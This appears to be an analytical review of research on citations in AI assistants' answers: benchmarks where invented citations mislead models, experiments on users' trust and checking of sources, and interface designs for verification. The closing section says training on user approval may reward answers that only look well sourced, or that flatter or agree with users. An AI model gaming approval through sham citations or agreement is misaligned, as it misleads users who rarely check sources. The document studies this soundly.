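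Khurana and colleagues interpret the errors on true claims as a failure of reasoning under the pressure of authority. But Llama, GPT and Claude made more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones, as we would expect if an unfamiliar citation made them more likely to reject any claim. For Claude Haiku 4.5, errors rose by 15 points on true claims and fell by 6.5 points on false ones, an average increase of about 4 points, so the citation may have changed which errors it made more than how many. A greater tendency to reject claims doesn't explain the results for the two Gemma models and Phi-4, which did worse on both kinds of claim.

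The results for different sources also fit poorly with the idea that models defer to authority. An invented paper in an obscure journal had about the same effect as one in a famous journal, and the region suggested by the author's surname made no meaningful difference. The wording of the citation mattered more. Prompts that opened with "According to" and the source were among the most harmful in five of the seven models, while giving only the author's name and the year did the least harm in six.

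### What AuthorityBench can't show

Real citations also raised the error rate on true claims in six of the seven models, and Khurana and colleagues conclude that citations cause problems even when they are genuine. But a citation counts as "real" in this study if the publication exists, even if it doesn't support the claim. The general-knowledge claims come from a Wikipedia-based collection with no scholarly references, so Khurana and colleagues attached real references from science, medicine and law. A true claim about a film could therefore come with a citation to a medical paper. The judge might mark a response as wrong for objecting to this mismatch, even though the objection is valid.

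The mismatch between claims and sources may explain much of the effect. With an invented citation, the error rate on true general-knowledge claims reached about 77% for Llama and Claude, while legal claims were much less affected. DeepSeek's error rate on legal claims was 7.0% when the citation came from law and 35.7% when it came from another field. The study includes too few well-matched, supporting citations to show how models respond to good ones.

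The judge, Qwen3-8B, is another weakness because it is a small model and could not look up whether a source existed or what it contained. Khurana and colleagues had two researchers label 1,500 responses and report a kappa of 0.83, which is high. But the judge gave only a yes or no, so an error could mean the tested model denied a true claim, or accepted it and invented details about the paper. Claude Haiku 4.5's 32% error rate on true claims with no citation seems too high to consist mainly of denials.

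The study's figures also contradict its statement that every model did worst on true claims with invented citations. Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek V3.2 both had higher error rates on false claims with no citation. The two commercial models were small, inexpensive versions, so the results may not apply to flagship models.

### An earlier study of false claims

AuthorityBench extends FalseCite, an earlier benchmark built from about 82,000 false claims and described in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025). FalseCite presents each claim to a model in three ways: alone, with a randomly chosen source, and with a source whose subject matches the claim. For example, a false claim about the Backstreet Boys might come with a reference to "experts at PopCulture.com".

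| Model | No citation | Random source | Matching source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62.5% | 77.9% | 70.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 53.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0% | 63.6% | 61.0% |

All three models hallucinated more with a citation, and GPT-4o-mini's rate rose by about 40 points. But in AuthorityBench, three of the seven models, including the newer GPT 5.4 mini, made fewer errors on false claims when those claims came with an invented citation. Newer models may be harder to mislead, but the studies also used different prompts and judges, so the comparison can't establish this.

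Mao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, which had been right 75.2% of the time on another hallucination test. It had no internet access and often relied on whether a source sounded plausible. In one case, Mistral said *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the Golden State Warriors play only in California. GPT-4.1 did not flag a hallucination, although the newspaper had published no such report and the team also plays elsewhere. GPT-4.1 was more likely to flag implausible sources, which may partly explain why random sources appeared to do more harm than matching ones. FalseCite also contains no true claims, so it can't show whether a model accepts any claim with a citation or handles citations badly in general.

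### Being given a citation and being asked for one

In these two studies, the researchers wrote the citation into the prompt, and the model only had to respond to the claim. Neither study tested whether asking an assistant to cite its sources makes it less accurate, although people sometimes take them as evidence that it does. Testing this requires asking the same question with and without the request for sources, as Naboulsi did for models working from memory and Zhang and colleagues did for models with documents.

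The AuthorityBench paper encourages the confusion by describing its results as directly relevant to retrieval systems and warning developers not to assume that citing sources makes answers more reliable. Retrieval gives the model a document's text to compare with the claim, whereas AuthorityBench gave it only a name, a venue and a year. A model that handles bare references badly could still use documents well.

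The results are more relevant when a user asks an assistant to check a claim from an essay or social media post that names a study, or when a retrieved page attributes a claim to a source the assistant hasn't read. In the first case, the user can ask about the claim with and without the reference and see whether the answer changes.

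## What citations do to users' trust

A citation can change users' trust without changing their reliance, or the reverse. Trust is a user's belief that an answer or assistant is dependable, which researchers usually measure with a rating scale. Reliance is what the user does with the answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which takes this distinction from earlier research on how people use machines, adds that appropriate reliance also depends on whether the advice is accurate. A citation that made people trust every answer more would help when the answer was right and do harm when it was wrong. Researchers therefore need to know both whether citations raise trust and whether they help people tell good answers from bad ones.

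### Relevant and random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and software cut them to three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed its web address only when the participant hovered over it.

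Software added all the citations after GPT-4 had answered, by searching Google for matching pages. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, it replaced these pages with ones found for other participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon might come with a link about mortgages.

Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The gains of 0.37 and 0.44 points are small compared with how much the ratings varied, at about 0.16 and 0.19 standard deviations (by convention, 0.2 is a small effect). The difference between one citation and five was not statistically significant. Ding, Facciani and colleagues suggest that a single citation may be enough to reassure people.

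They then estimated the effect of relevance, adjusting for participants' age, education, politics and other characteristics:

change in trust = 0.394 (if the answer has a citation) − 0.268 (if that citation is random)

A relevant citation thus raised trust by 0.394 points and a random one by 0.126. The abstract of the published version, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), reports that even random citations increased trust. But the paper has no test comparing all the answers with random citations to those with none. Each of the two estimates above has a standard error of about 0.09, so a net gain of 0.126 could easily be due to chance.

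The paper directly compares random citations with no citations only for answers whose citations participants checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, and the difference was not significant. The sample was also small, since participants checked only 193 answers in total, including those with relevant citations. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether an irrelevant citation raises trust.

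There is also reason to doubt that random citations raised trust less than relevant ones did. Participants could discover that a citation was random only by moving the mouse over it, which they did for 9.8% of the answers with citations. On the rest, random and relevant citations looked the same. If the whole drop of 0.268 came from the checked answers, trust in those would have had to fall by about 2.7 points, but checked answers with random citations scored only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. The researchers also tested whether finding a random citation made people trust later answers less, and found no such decline.

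Chance differences between the groups may explain the result. The analysis treats the 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten and some people probably rate everything highly. If ratings from the same person had a correlation of 0.3, for example, the true standard errors would be about 1.9 times as large. The effect of a relevant citation would still be just over twice its standard error, but the penalty for a random one would be less than twice its standard error. The evidence that citations raise trust is therefore stronger than the evidence that their relevance matters.

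### Does checking lower trust?

The published abstract also reports a significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations. The experiment shows only a correlation, not that checking the citations lowered trust. Participants chose which citations to check, and the statistical analysis used trust to predict checking rather than checking to predict trust.

Users may well have distrusted the answer before they checked it. The researchers based their hypothesis on the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust, in which trusting someone means not monitoring them. For example, a customer who distrusts a mechanic may stand and watch the work, and the watching is a sign of distrust, not its cause. A difficult question could also make people both trust the answer less and check it more.

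One result is slight evidence against the idea that checking lowers trust. Of the participants who saw five citations, 59 of 101 checked at least one, compared with 24 of 96 who saw a single citation. The researchers assigned these groups at random, so showing more citations probably caused the extra checking (although it is also easier to touch one of five citations with the mouse by accident). The five-citation group trusted the answers slightly more on average, when it should have trusted them less if checking did much damage to trust. Having more citations could have offset some of the damage, so a better test would be an experiment that told a random subset of participants to check.

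People also check answers they have no particular reason to doubt. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. Asked why they double-checked answers, 58.5% said they wanted to be sure the information was accurate for their own use, 52.2% wanted to be sure before sharing it, and 38.9% did so when the subject was important. Someone who asks about a medicine dose might believe the answer and still look it up. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) similarly argues against treating checking as simply the opposite of trust, and suggests that recent errors and the situation may matter more than a person's general attitude.

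### When the links are wrong

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence that bad citations can raise trust. In a preregistered experiment with a sample representative of the US population, links raised trust in AI search answers even when the links were wrong or invented.

This is plausible, because a reader who doesn't open a link is unlikely to discover that it is bad. The link may also suggest that the assistant did some work. One of eight people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed said that a link made it seem as though the assistant "actually went in and did research". In the experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues, that impression would have been false, because GPT-4 had finished writing before the search began.

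*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding from 20 people who used Microsoft's Copilot in the Edge browser to find information and plan things. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy to participants but didn't make them feel they needed to check. When they did check facts, they often used the same sources as Copilot. Doing so can reveal that Copilot misread a page, but is much less likely to reveal that the page itself is wrong.

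### A larger experiment with weaker results

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults and found that showing sources had little effect. Each participant looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The chatbot answered a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dosage of a blood-pressure drug, and half the versions of the answer were wrong. The wrong plant advice was to water the plant every day and put it in direct sunlight.

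Some participants saw only the answer. Others saw source icons beneath it, one of three kinds of confidence indicator, or source icons with a sentence about how well other sources agreed. Participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated their trust and overall impression again.

Before participants learned this, source icons did not produce significantly higher trust than the answer alone. They did produce more trust than confidence percentages (*d* = 0.16), and a more favourable impression of the chatbot than either percentages or a prominent confidence bubble. All these effects were small. Across the six conditions, the type of indicator explained about 0.3% of the variation in trust not explained by other factors.

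After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, while correctness had a very large one (*d* = 1.94). This is unsurprising, because someone who knows that an answer is wrong no longer needs a source icon to judge it. The result suggests that having shown sources does not help a chatbot keep people's trust once they know it was wrong. However, ordinary users are rarely told whether an answer is right, so the result is weak evidence of how long a citation's effect lasts in normal use.

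Participants were also poor at spotting errors by themselves. They rated the correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63. They therefore had good reason to look for other signals, which makes the weak effect of the icons more puzzling.

### Why the experiments disagree

The design of Warren and colleagues' experiment probably explains some of the difference. Participants looked at a static picture, so they couldn't open a source or see its address. They also had no decision to make and nothing to gain from judging the answer correctly, which may have given them less reason to notice the icons. Warren and colleagues mention both limitations.

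Using icons instead of links seems less likely to be the main reason. The bracketed numbers in the experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues gave even less information about the sources until participants moved the mouse over them, and nine times out of ten they didn't. But those participants could have checked the sources, and that possibility may itself be reassuring.

The number of answers each participant saw may also have mattered. Someone who sees ten cited answers has more chances to notice the citations than someone who sees a single screenshot, and ten ratings per person average out some of the variation between questions. Neither experiment let participants compare cited and uncited answers, so a lack of contrast can't explain why only one found an effect.

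The results may not conflict as much as they appear to, because Warren and colleagues' test of source icons involved only a fraction of their 5,151 participants. Roughly 520 saw only source icons and 520 saw the plain answer, while the other 4,100 or so saw some form of confidence indicator. With groups of this size, and a correction for comparing all six conditions with one another, a difference would need to be about 0.18 standard deviations to count as significant. Ding, Facciani and colleagues found effects of 0.16 and 0.19, and Warren and colleagues' test would have had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of that size.

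Together, the experiments suggest that citations usually raise trust a little. Li and Aral's result is the best evidence that citations with bad links can do so too. None of these experiments varied the format, the number of answers and the chance to click separately, so they can't show how much each contributes.

### Confidence labels

An assistant can also show a confidence level with an answer. Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted this but disagreed about what it meant. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that matched the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during the same interview.

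In the experiment, Warren and colleagues assigned high- and low-confidence indicators to answers without regard to correctness. Participants rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 with a high-confidence indicator and 3.62 with a low-confidence one. This gap is about as large as the one between their ratings of correct and incorrect answers.

Most interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed exact, yet percentages produced the lowest trust in the experiment. That result averages trust in answers marked 85% for high confidence and 30% for low, and "30%" may sound worse than "low confidence". People felt best able to judge an answer when it came with source icons and a sentence about agreement between sources, but this combination was no more reliable a guide than the other indicators.

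Once participants learned the truth, their trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and 0.41 points after low-confidence ones. Part of this difference is probably because trust started higher for the high-confidence answers. Warren and colleagues also found that confident errors were especially damaging, and suggest that developers may do better to err on the side of caution. Searching can make a model's stated confidence less accurate, so when a confidence label appears beside a list of sources, both the label and the sources could mislead people.

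### Whether trust becomes better placed

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how people used an AI assistant's answers as well as how they felt about them. The study gave 308 people eight difficult two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each one and was right half the time. Its responses came with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. Participants then gave their own final answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7.

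| What Theta gave | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

(With the answer alone, people agreed more with wrong answers than right ones because Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

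Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised agreement with correct ones by about 6, so people were better at choosing which answers to rely on. Explanations increased agreement with both correct and wrong answers. They helped people spot an error mainly when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one wrong response included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by figures that put the share at about half.

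When Theta was wrong, however, participants who had sources were more confident in their final answers, even though more than two thirds of those answers were still wrong. An experimenter would have missed this false reassurance by measuring only agreement, and would have concluded that sources made matters worse by measuring only confidence.

Commercial assistants normally explain their answers, so the last two rows of the table are the closest to everyday use. In those rows, adding sources cut agreement with wrong answers by about 6 points and raised agreement with correct ones by less than 2. The overall benefit depends on how often the assistant is right. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, adding sources to its explanations would raise the share of correct final answers from about 72% to 74%. With sources but no explanation, the share would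 be only 69%, because people would reject too many correct answers.

### Why the sources helped

Kim and colleagues took the sources from Perplexity and found that they were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate. When Theta was wrong, its sources therefore tended to contradict it. For the question about Brazil, a reader could work out the right answer from population figures on the linked pages. Forty-five participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources.

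Participants also spent longer on questions with sources, especially when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources raised the average time from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes for wrong answers and from 1.05 to 1.24 minutes for correct ones. This suggests that some people noticed a conflict and tried to resolve it.

Participants opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source still usually ended up with the wrong answer, but they were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources and opened none. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of clicking.

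The benefit would probably shrink or reverse with worse sources. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant links could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy, which is what Li and Aral found. A page that contains the same error as the answer could be even worse, because a careful reader who checked it would find the error confirmed.

How easily people can inspect the evidence may also matter. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that linked to the steps of a data analysis, shown in a floating window. Participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. They rated incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with either no explanation or the analysis code. According to the study, the citations worked better than code because the steps were easier to follow. The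 study measured perceived accuracy, so it complements Kim and colleagues' results but doesn't show what people would have done with the claims.

### When the assistant admits it has no source

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked 21 crowd workers which of two answers they trusted more. One answer in each pair was better by design. In some pairs, for example, software had built the better answer from relevant passages, while a model had written the other without them. The workers compared each pair twice, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanations listed supporting passages, linked individual statements to sources, or described how much of the topic the answer covered.

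Workers favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. In 69 cases, they switched from the worse answer to the better one. Links for individual statements accounted for 27 of these switches, lists of passages for 23 and notes on coverage for 19.

This is a large improvement, but the worse answers came with candid warnings. An answer written from memory was labelled as having "no traceable origin", and one with a narrow focus had a notice about what it left out. The experiment therefore tested accurate labels that identified the weaker answer, whereas a commercial assistant might give that answer a plausible citation. Six workers completed all five sets of questions and supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the results depend heavily on a few people.

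Łajewska and Balog report that sources influenced trust only for factual or technical questions. They base this on workers' written comments, such as "Sources are not needed for subjective questions". This is reasonable, since a link can show when a film came out but not whether it is any good. But the experiment didn't test it by pairing the same kind of explanation with both types of question. The researchers mostly chose factual questions for the two kinds of source explanation and complex or controversial ones for the notes on coverage, so it is hard to separate the effect of the question from that of the explanation.

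### Mismatched citations and "I'm not sure"

If people trust citations without reading them, an expression of doubt might prompt them to check. Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, tested this in a pilot study with six participants, who answered unfamiliar trivia questions with help from a chatbot. The chatbot began some of its answers with "I'm not sure". Each answer had a citation that either supported it or led to a real but unrelated page.

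Participants checked the source 70% of the time when the chatbot expressed doubt and 30% of the time when it didn't. When they checked, they adopted 58% of the answers with matching citations but only 16% of those with mismatched ones. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that people can use sources well once they look at them.

The effect on all answers, checked or not, was much smaller.

| Citation | Adopted without "I'm not sure" | Adopted with "I'm not sure" |
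|---|---|---|
| Matching | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| Mismatched | 60.0% | 50.0% |

In Sohn and colleagues' study, which had 60 answers in each condition, expressing doubt reduced adoption by four answers when the citation matched and by six when it didn't. That difference of two answers is far too small to support their conclusion that doubt mainly discourages people from adopting answers with mismatched citations.

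The figures also suggest that, when participants did not check an answer, they adopted nearly all of those with mismatched citations but only about 60% of those with matching ones. This is odd because they hadn't opened the source to see which was which. With six participants, the difference could be chance, or the reported averages may contain a mistake.

The pilot also can't show whether expressing doubt helped participants rely on correct answers and reject incorrect ones. Half of the chatbot's answers were correct, and Sohn and colleagues varied this independently of whether the citation matched. A participant who rejected an answer because its citation was unrelated could therefore have rejected a correct answer. The published results don't separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

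## Whether users check the sources

A reader can catch a bad citation only by opening the source and noticing that it doesn't support the answer. In the trust experiments, participants looked at the sources for 10% to 25% of the answers that cited any. People using ordinary search pages seem to look at sources even less often.

### Clicks on Google's AI Overviews

Google shows an AI Overview, a short AI-written summary with links to sources, above the results of some searches. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) studied the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to let software record the pages they visited in March 2025. The panel made 91,121 visits to Google results pages, and about 18% of their searches produced an overview. People clicked on a source in the overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked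 on a search result in 8% of visits to these pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They were also more likely to stop browsing after visiting a page with an overview (26% compared with 16%).

The 1% figure is approximate. The researchers collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, and saved at most three sources for each overview, so a click on a fourth source didn't count. They also inferred clicks from the next page a person visited, so they couldn't tell which link the person used if an overview cited a page that also appeared in the ordinary results.

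These data also can't show that overviews cause people to click less, because Google chooses which searches get one. Longer searches and those phrased as questions were more likely to produce an overview. Someone who types "how long do you boil an egg" wants one fact and may not click anything, while someone who types the name of their bank wants to visit its website. These searches would lead to different numbers of clicks even if overviews had no effect. The difference in clicks between searches with and without overviews remained after the researchers adjusted for the wording of the search and each person's habits, but those adjustments don't fully account for what people were looking for.

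*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) provides better evidence of cause, from an experiment in which 1,065 US Chrome users installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for those who couldn't, a reduction of about 38%. On other searches, the two groups clicked about equally often. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8% and reported that links inside the overviews drew only about 8% of all clicks.

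The experiment shows that overviews lead people to visit fewer sources, but this may not mean that people check less. Without an overview, people often have to open a page to find the answer, while those who have read an overview may open a page to verify it. The experiment doesn't show how many of the lost visits would have exposed an error.

### How people question chatbots

Chatbot users rarely open sources, even when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked twelve undergraduates to assess answers from nine assistants, without mentioning references. Hover and click rates for the references stayed below 25% for every assistant. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Its answers averaged 9.5 references, so if those rates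 are per reference, the students opened about one per answer. The students were mostly satisfied with the answers, including those from assistants with less accurate references. Twelve students are too few to rank the assistants reliably, and the products have changed since the researchers collected the references in July 2025.

Users can also question an answer by replying to it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, by Ahana Biswas and Yu-Ru Lin, examined 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, taken from two collections of real conversations. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. Of the answers in those pairs, 31.9% used attribution language, such as mentioning research or experts, but only 1.33% contained a web address.

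A reviewer checked a small sample of the answers that software had flagged for attribution and found it in only 67% of them, which would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%. The 1.33% probably understates how many answers came with links, because the records may have lost many of the links that users saw. Only 0.5% of Perplexity's recorded answers contained a web address, although linking to sources is a central feature of the product. Even so, assistants often seem to refer to an authority without giving the reader a way to check it.

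Users questioned 28.7% of the answers, either by asking for support ("What is your source?") or by disputing a claim. This is much higher than the click rates, but it counts only people who replied. Asking an assistant whether it is sure is also a weak check, and the records don't show whether anyone opened a source or looked elsewhere. A language model sorted the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about 90% of those it labelled as questioning, but nobody measured how many questioning replies the model missed.

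The questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In a tenth of the conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned about 71% of answers or more. Users were also more likely to question answers that contained a web address, even after Biswas and Lin adjusted for platform, topic and answer length. The address may have given them something to dispute, or people who ask for links may be more sceptical.

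People say they check more than these figures might suggest. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, only 39 said they never verified answers and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were looking up more information online and reviewing the assistant's sources. These reports are compatible with low click rates, because someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say they sometimes check. One interviewee said she would click on a source, but probably not if she was in a rush.

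### Researchers and their references

Researchers know how to look up a reference and have professional reasons to do it, but many don't. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers about their habits and received 94 valid responses. 41.5% said they copied entries in BibTeX, a standard format for bibliographic records, without checking them. Among the 75 who used AI tools, 17.3% cited papers suggested by AI without reading them, although 41.3% said they often or very often came across invented references.

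Peer review provides little protection against fake references. Of the 30 respondents who answered as reviewers, 76.7% said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected that a submission contained a fake one. The sample is small, and reviewers may check less than they reported because people tend to overstate their diligence.

Xu and colleagues also searched 56,381 papers from eight computer science conferences for invalid references and found at least one in 1.07% of them. The annual rate averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. More researchers were using AI to write by then, but the timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. People also spread errors by copying. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for a paper on a method called AugMix, possibly because the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers,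 supplied it.

Software flagged 2,530 of the 2.2 million references, and a team of 16 spent about a month reviewing the flagged ones by hand. The team checked only whether the cited works existed, not whether they supported the claims.

### How many bad citations readers would catch

The share of unsupported citations that readers catch is

share caught = share of sources opened × share of mismatches noticed

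Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 citations and 250 of them don't support the statement beside them, which is close to the rate Liu and colleagues found in 2023. The table shows how many of those 250 faulty citations readers would catch.

| Share of sources opened | Caught if readers notice 40% of mismatches | Caught if readers notice 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2 |
| 12% | 12 | 24 |
| 25% | 25 | 50 |
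| 75% | 75 | 150 |

The first row uses the click rate for AI Overviews, and the second uses ChatGPT's click rate in the student study. At 1%, readers would catch only two or three of the 250 mismatches, even if they noticed every one in the sources they opened. The real number could be higher if people mainly open sources that look doubtful. It could be lower because the 1% counts visits that led to a click on any of an overview's sources, and some of those people probably wanted more information rather than to check a claim.

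One user's check also does little for other users, because an assistant typically writes each answer for one person. If that person misses an error, nobody else is likely to catch it. With a newspaper article, one reader can report an error and the paper can correct it for everyone.

### Making sources easier to check

To check an ordinary link, a reader has to open the page, find the relevant passage and compare it with the answer. Designers can make some of these steps easier or remove them.

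All nine assistants that Ouyang and Narechania examined put references in the text, and seven showed a preview, either a small label or a larger pop-up, when the user hovered over one. The students hovered more often than they clicked, which suggests they preferred a quick look. But a preview that gives only the page's title and website helps a reader tell who published the page without showing whether it supports the claim.

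Quoting the relevant passage saves users from searching the page for it. Warren and colleagues' interviewees liked excerpts for this reason, and they tended to prefer expandable panels in the conversation over pop-ups. Assistants can also highlight claims in the answer. Google Gemini's "Double-check response" feature marks well-supported claims in green and doubtful ones in red, and lets users click on them to see the sources.

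An experiment on fact-checking suggests that people will read evidence if it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict and two evidence documents that opened on the same page. One claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The evidence showed that this claim came from a misleading quotation, and that the original text said a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less.

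Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies with external links, people clicked only 10% to 28% of the time. The convenient layout probably increased checking, but the task may have too. Participants were deciding whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, which makes evidence more important than in casual use. The experiment had no group with links to outside pages, so it can't separate the effects of the layout and the task.

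### Full articles, passages and explanations

People who open the evidence still have to notice when it contradicts the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, tested how well people spotted wrong answers with different kinds of evidence. They gave 162 people 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, one article described motion-activated cameras, but the answer said researchers had used drones with thermal cameras.

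One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. The analysis excluded articles when participants had barely looked at this material, so it mostly measures what people noticed rather than whether they checked.

| Measure | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
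|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Correct answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows follow from the others. If h is the share of correct answers that people accepted and f is the share of wrong answers they accepted, then

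answers accepted = 0.7h + 0.3f

correct judgments = 0.7h + 0.3(1 − f)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives f = (answers accepted − correct judgments + 0.3) / 0.6, where f is the share of wrong answers that people accepted. With explanations, f = (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.595, so people caught only about 40% of the wrong answers.

The explanations saved the most time but made people much worse at finding errors. This is hard to see in the overall share of correct judgments, because anyone who accepted every answer would have been right 70% of the time. People who saw explanations also rated their trust in the AI that produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those with the full article and 4.3 for those with passages.

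The wording of the prompt may have contributed to this result. Irons and colleagues told participants that a second AI would check each answer and explain why it was correct or not, but they had prompted that model to justify the answer. It sometimes flagged a wrong answer anyway. A model prompted to look for errors might have been more helpful, so the result doesn't show that all AI-written explanations are harmful.

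People took 28% less time with passages than with the full article and caught at least as many errors. But they also rejected more correct answers, so the passages may have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling right from wrong. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, about 84% of their judgments would be correct with passages and 89% with the full article. Whether passages are worse depends on the use. For example, a lawyer loses a few minutes by wrongly doubting a sound citation, but may submit a bad one to a court after accepting it.

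The full article was most useful for answers that summarised findings or listed several things. People judged these answers more accurately with the article than with explanations. They also did somewhat better with the article than with passages, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Three paragraphs may leave out part of what a summary depends on.

Even the faster methods take too long for routine use. At 33 to 46 seconds per judgment, a user would need five to seven minutes to check the 9.5 references in an average ChatGPT answer. Long or technical sources would probably take longer than these articles, which were written for the general public.

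### Explanations alongside the evidence

Explanations did less harm in the fact-checking experiment, where participants could also read the evidence. Participants accepted wrong AI verdicts 35.5% of the time with no explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with one that described the AI's uncertainty. These differences weren't statistically significant. The explanations quoted the evidence, so participants could compare the two, and some said they spotted errors in the AI's reasoning this way. In the CSIRO experiment, people who saw an explanation had no article to compare it with.

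The explanations made people read less of the evidence. Among participants without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Reading less didn't noticeably increase their reliance on wrong verdicts in this study, but the documents were short and easy to reach. With longer documents or links to outside websites, more people might read only the explanation.

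### Linking a number to its calculation

Some claims have no passage to quote, because the assistant calculated them from data. The citations in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, by Po-Ming Law and colleagues, show the calculation instead. In one example, a chatbot reports that 31.3% of users abandon their purchases between adding an item to their cart and checking out. Hovering over the number shows that the chatbot counted only mobile visitors from South Africa, of whom 67.3% added an item to their cart and 36% reached the checkout. The reader can see that 31.3% is the difference between these figures, so it is a share of all the South African mobile visitors, not just of those who added an item.

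In a test of the design, 90 people rated ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four were wrong. In one, the chatbot had calculated a figure for visitors of all ages but presented it as the figure for those aged 45 to 70.

| Statements | No explanation | Computer code | Citation to the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

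Without an explanation, people rated the wrong statements slightly higher than the correct ones. With citations, people distinguished the two very well, but the citation design marked each wrong claim and the conflicting step in red, while the code had no such marks. The result therefore shows the value of an accurate error warning at least as much as that of a link to the calculation.

In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, all the statements were correct and nothing was marked in red. Ratings were similar for citations and code (2.55 and 2.44), and people reported understanding the chatbot's steps better with citations. To find out whether citations help people find errors on their own, researchers would need to repeat the test with wrong statements and no red marks, and record how long each check takes.

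## How commercial incentives shape citations, persona and engagement

Companies that make AI assistants learn what people like from ratings, side-by-side comparisons and records of how often users return. They can train a model to produce more of what people liked, or release a new version only if users respond well to it. Both methods depend on what users notice. Few users open the sources an assistant cites, so an answer that only looks well sourced may win as much approval as one that is. People may also reward an assistant for being friendly or for agreeing with them.

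### Votes for answers with more citations

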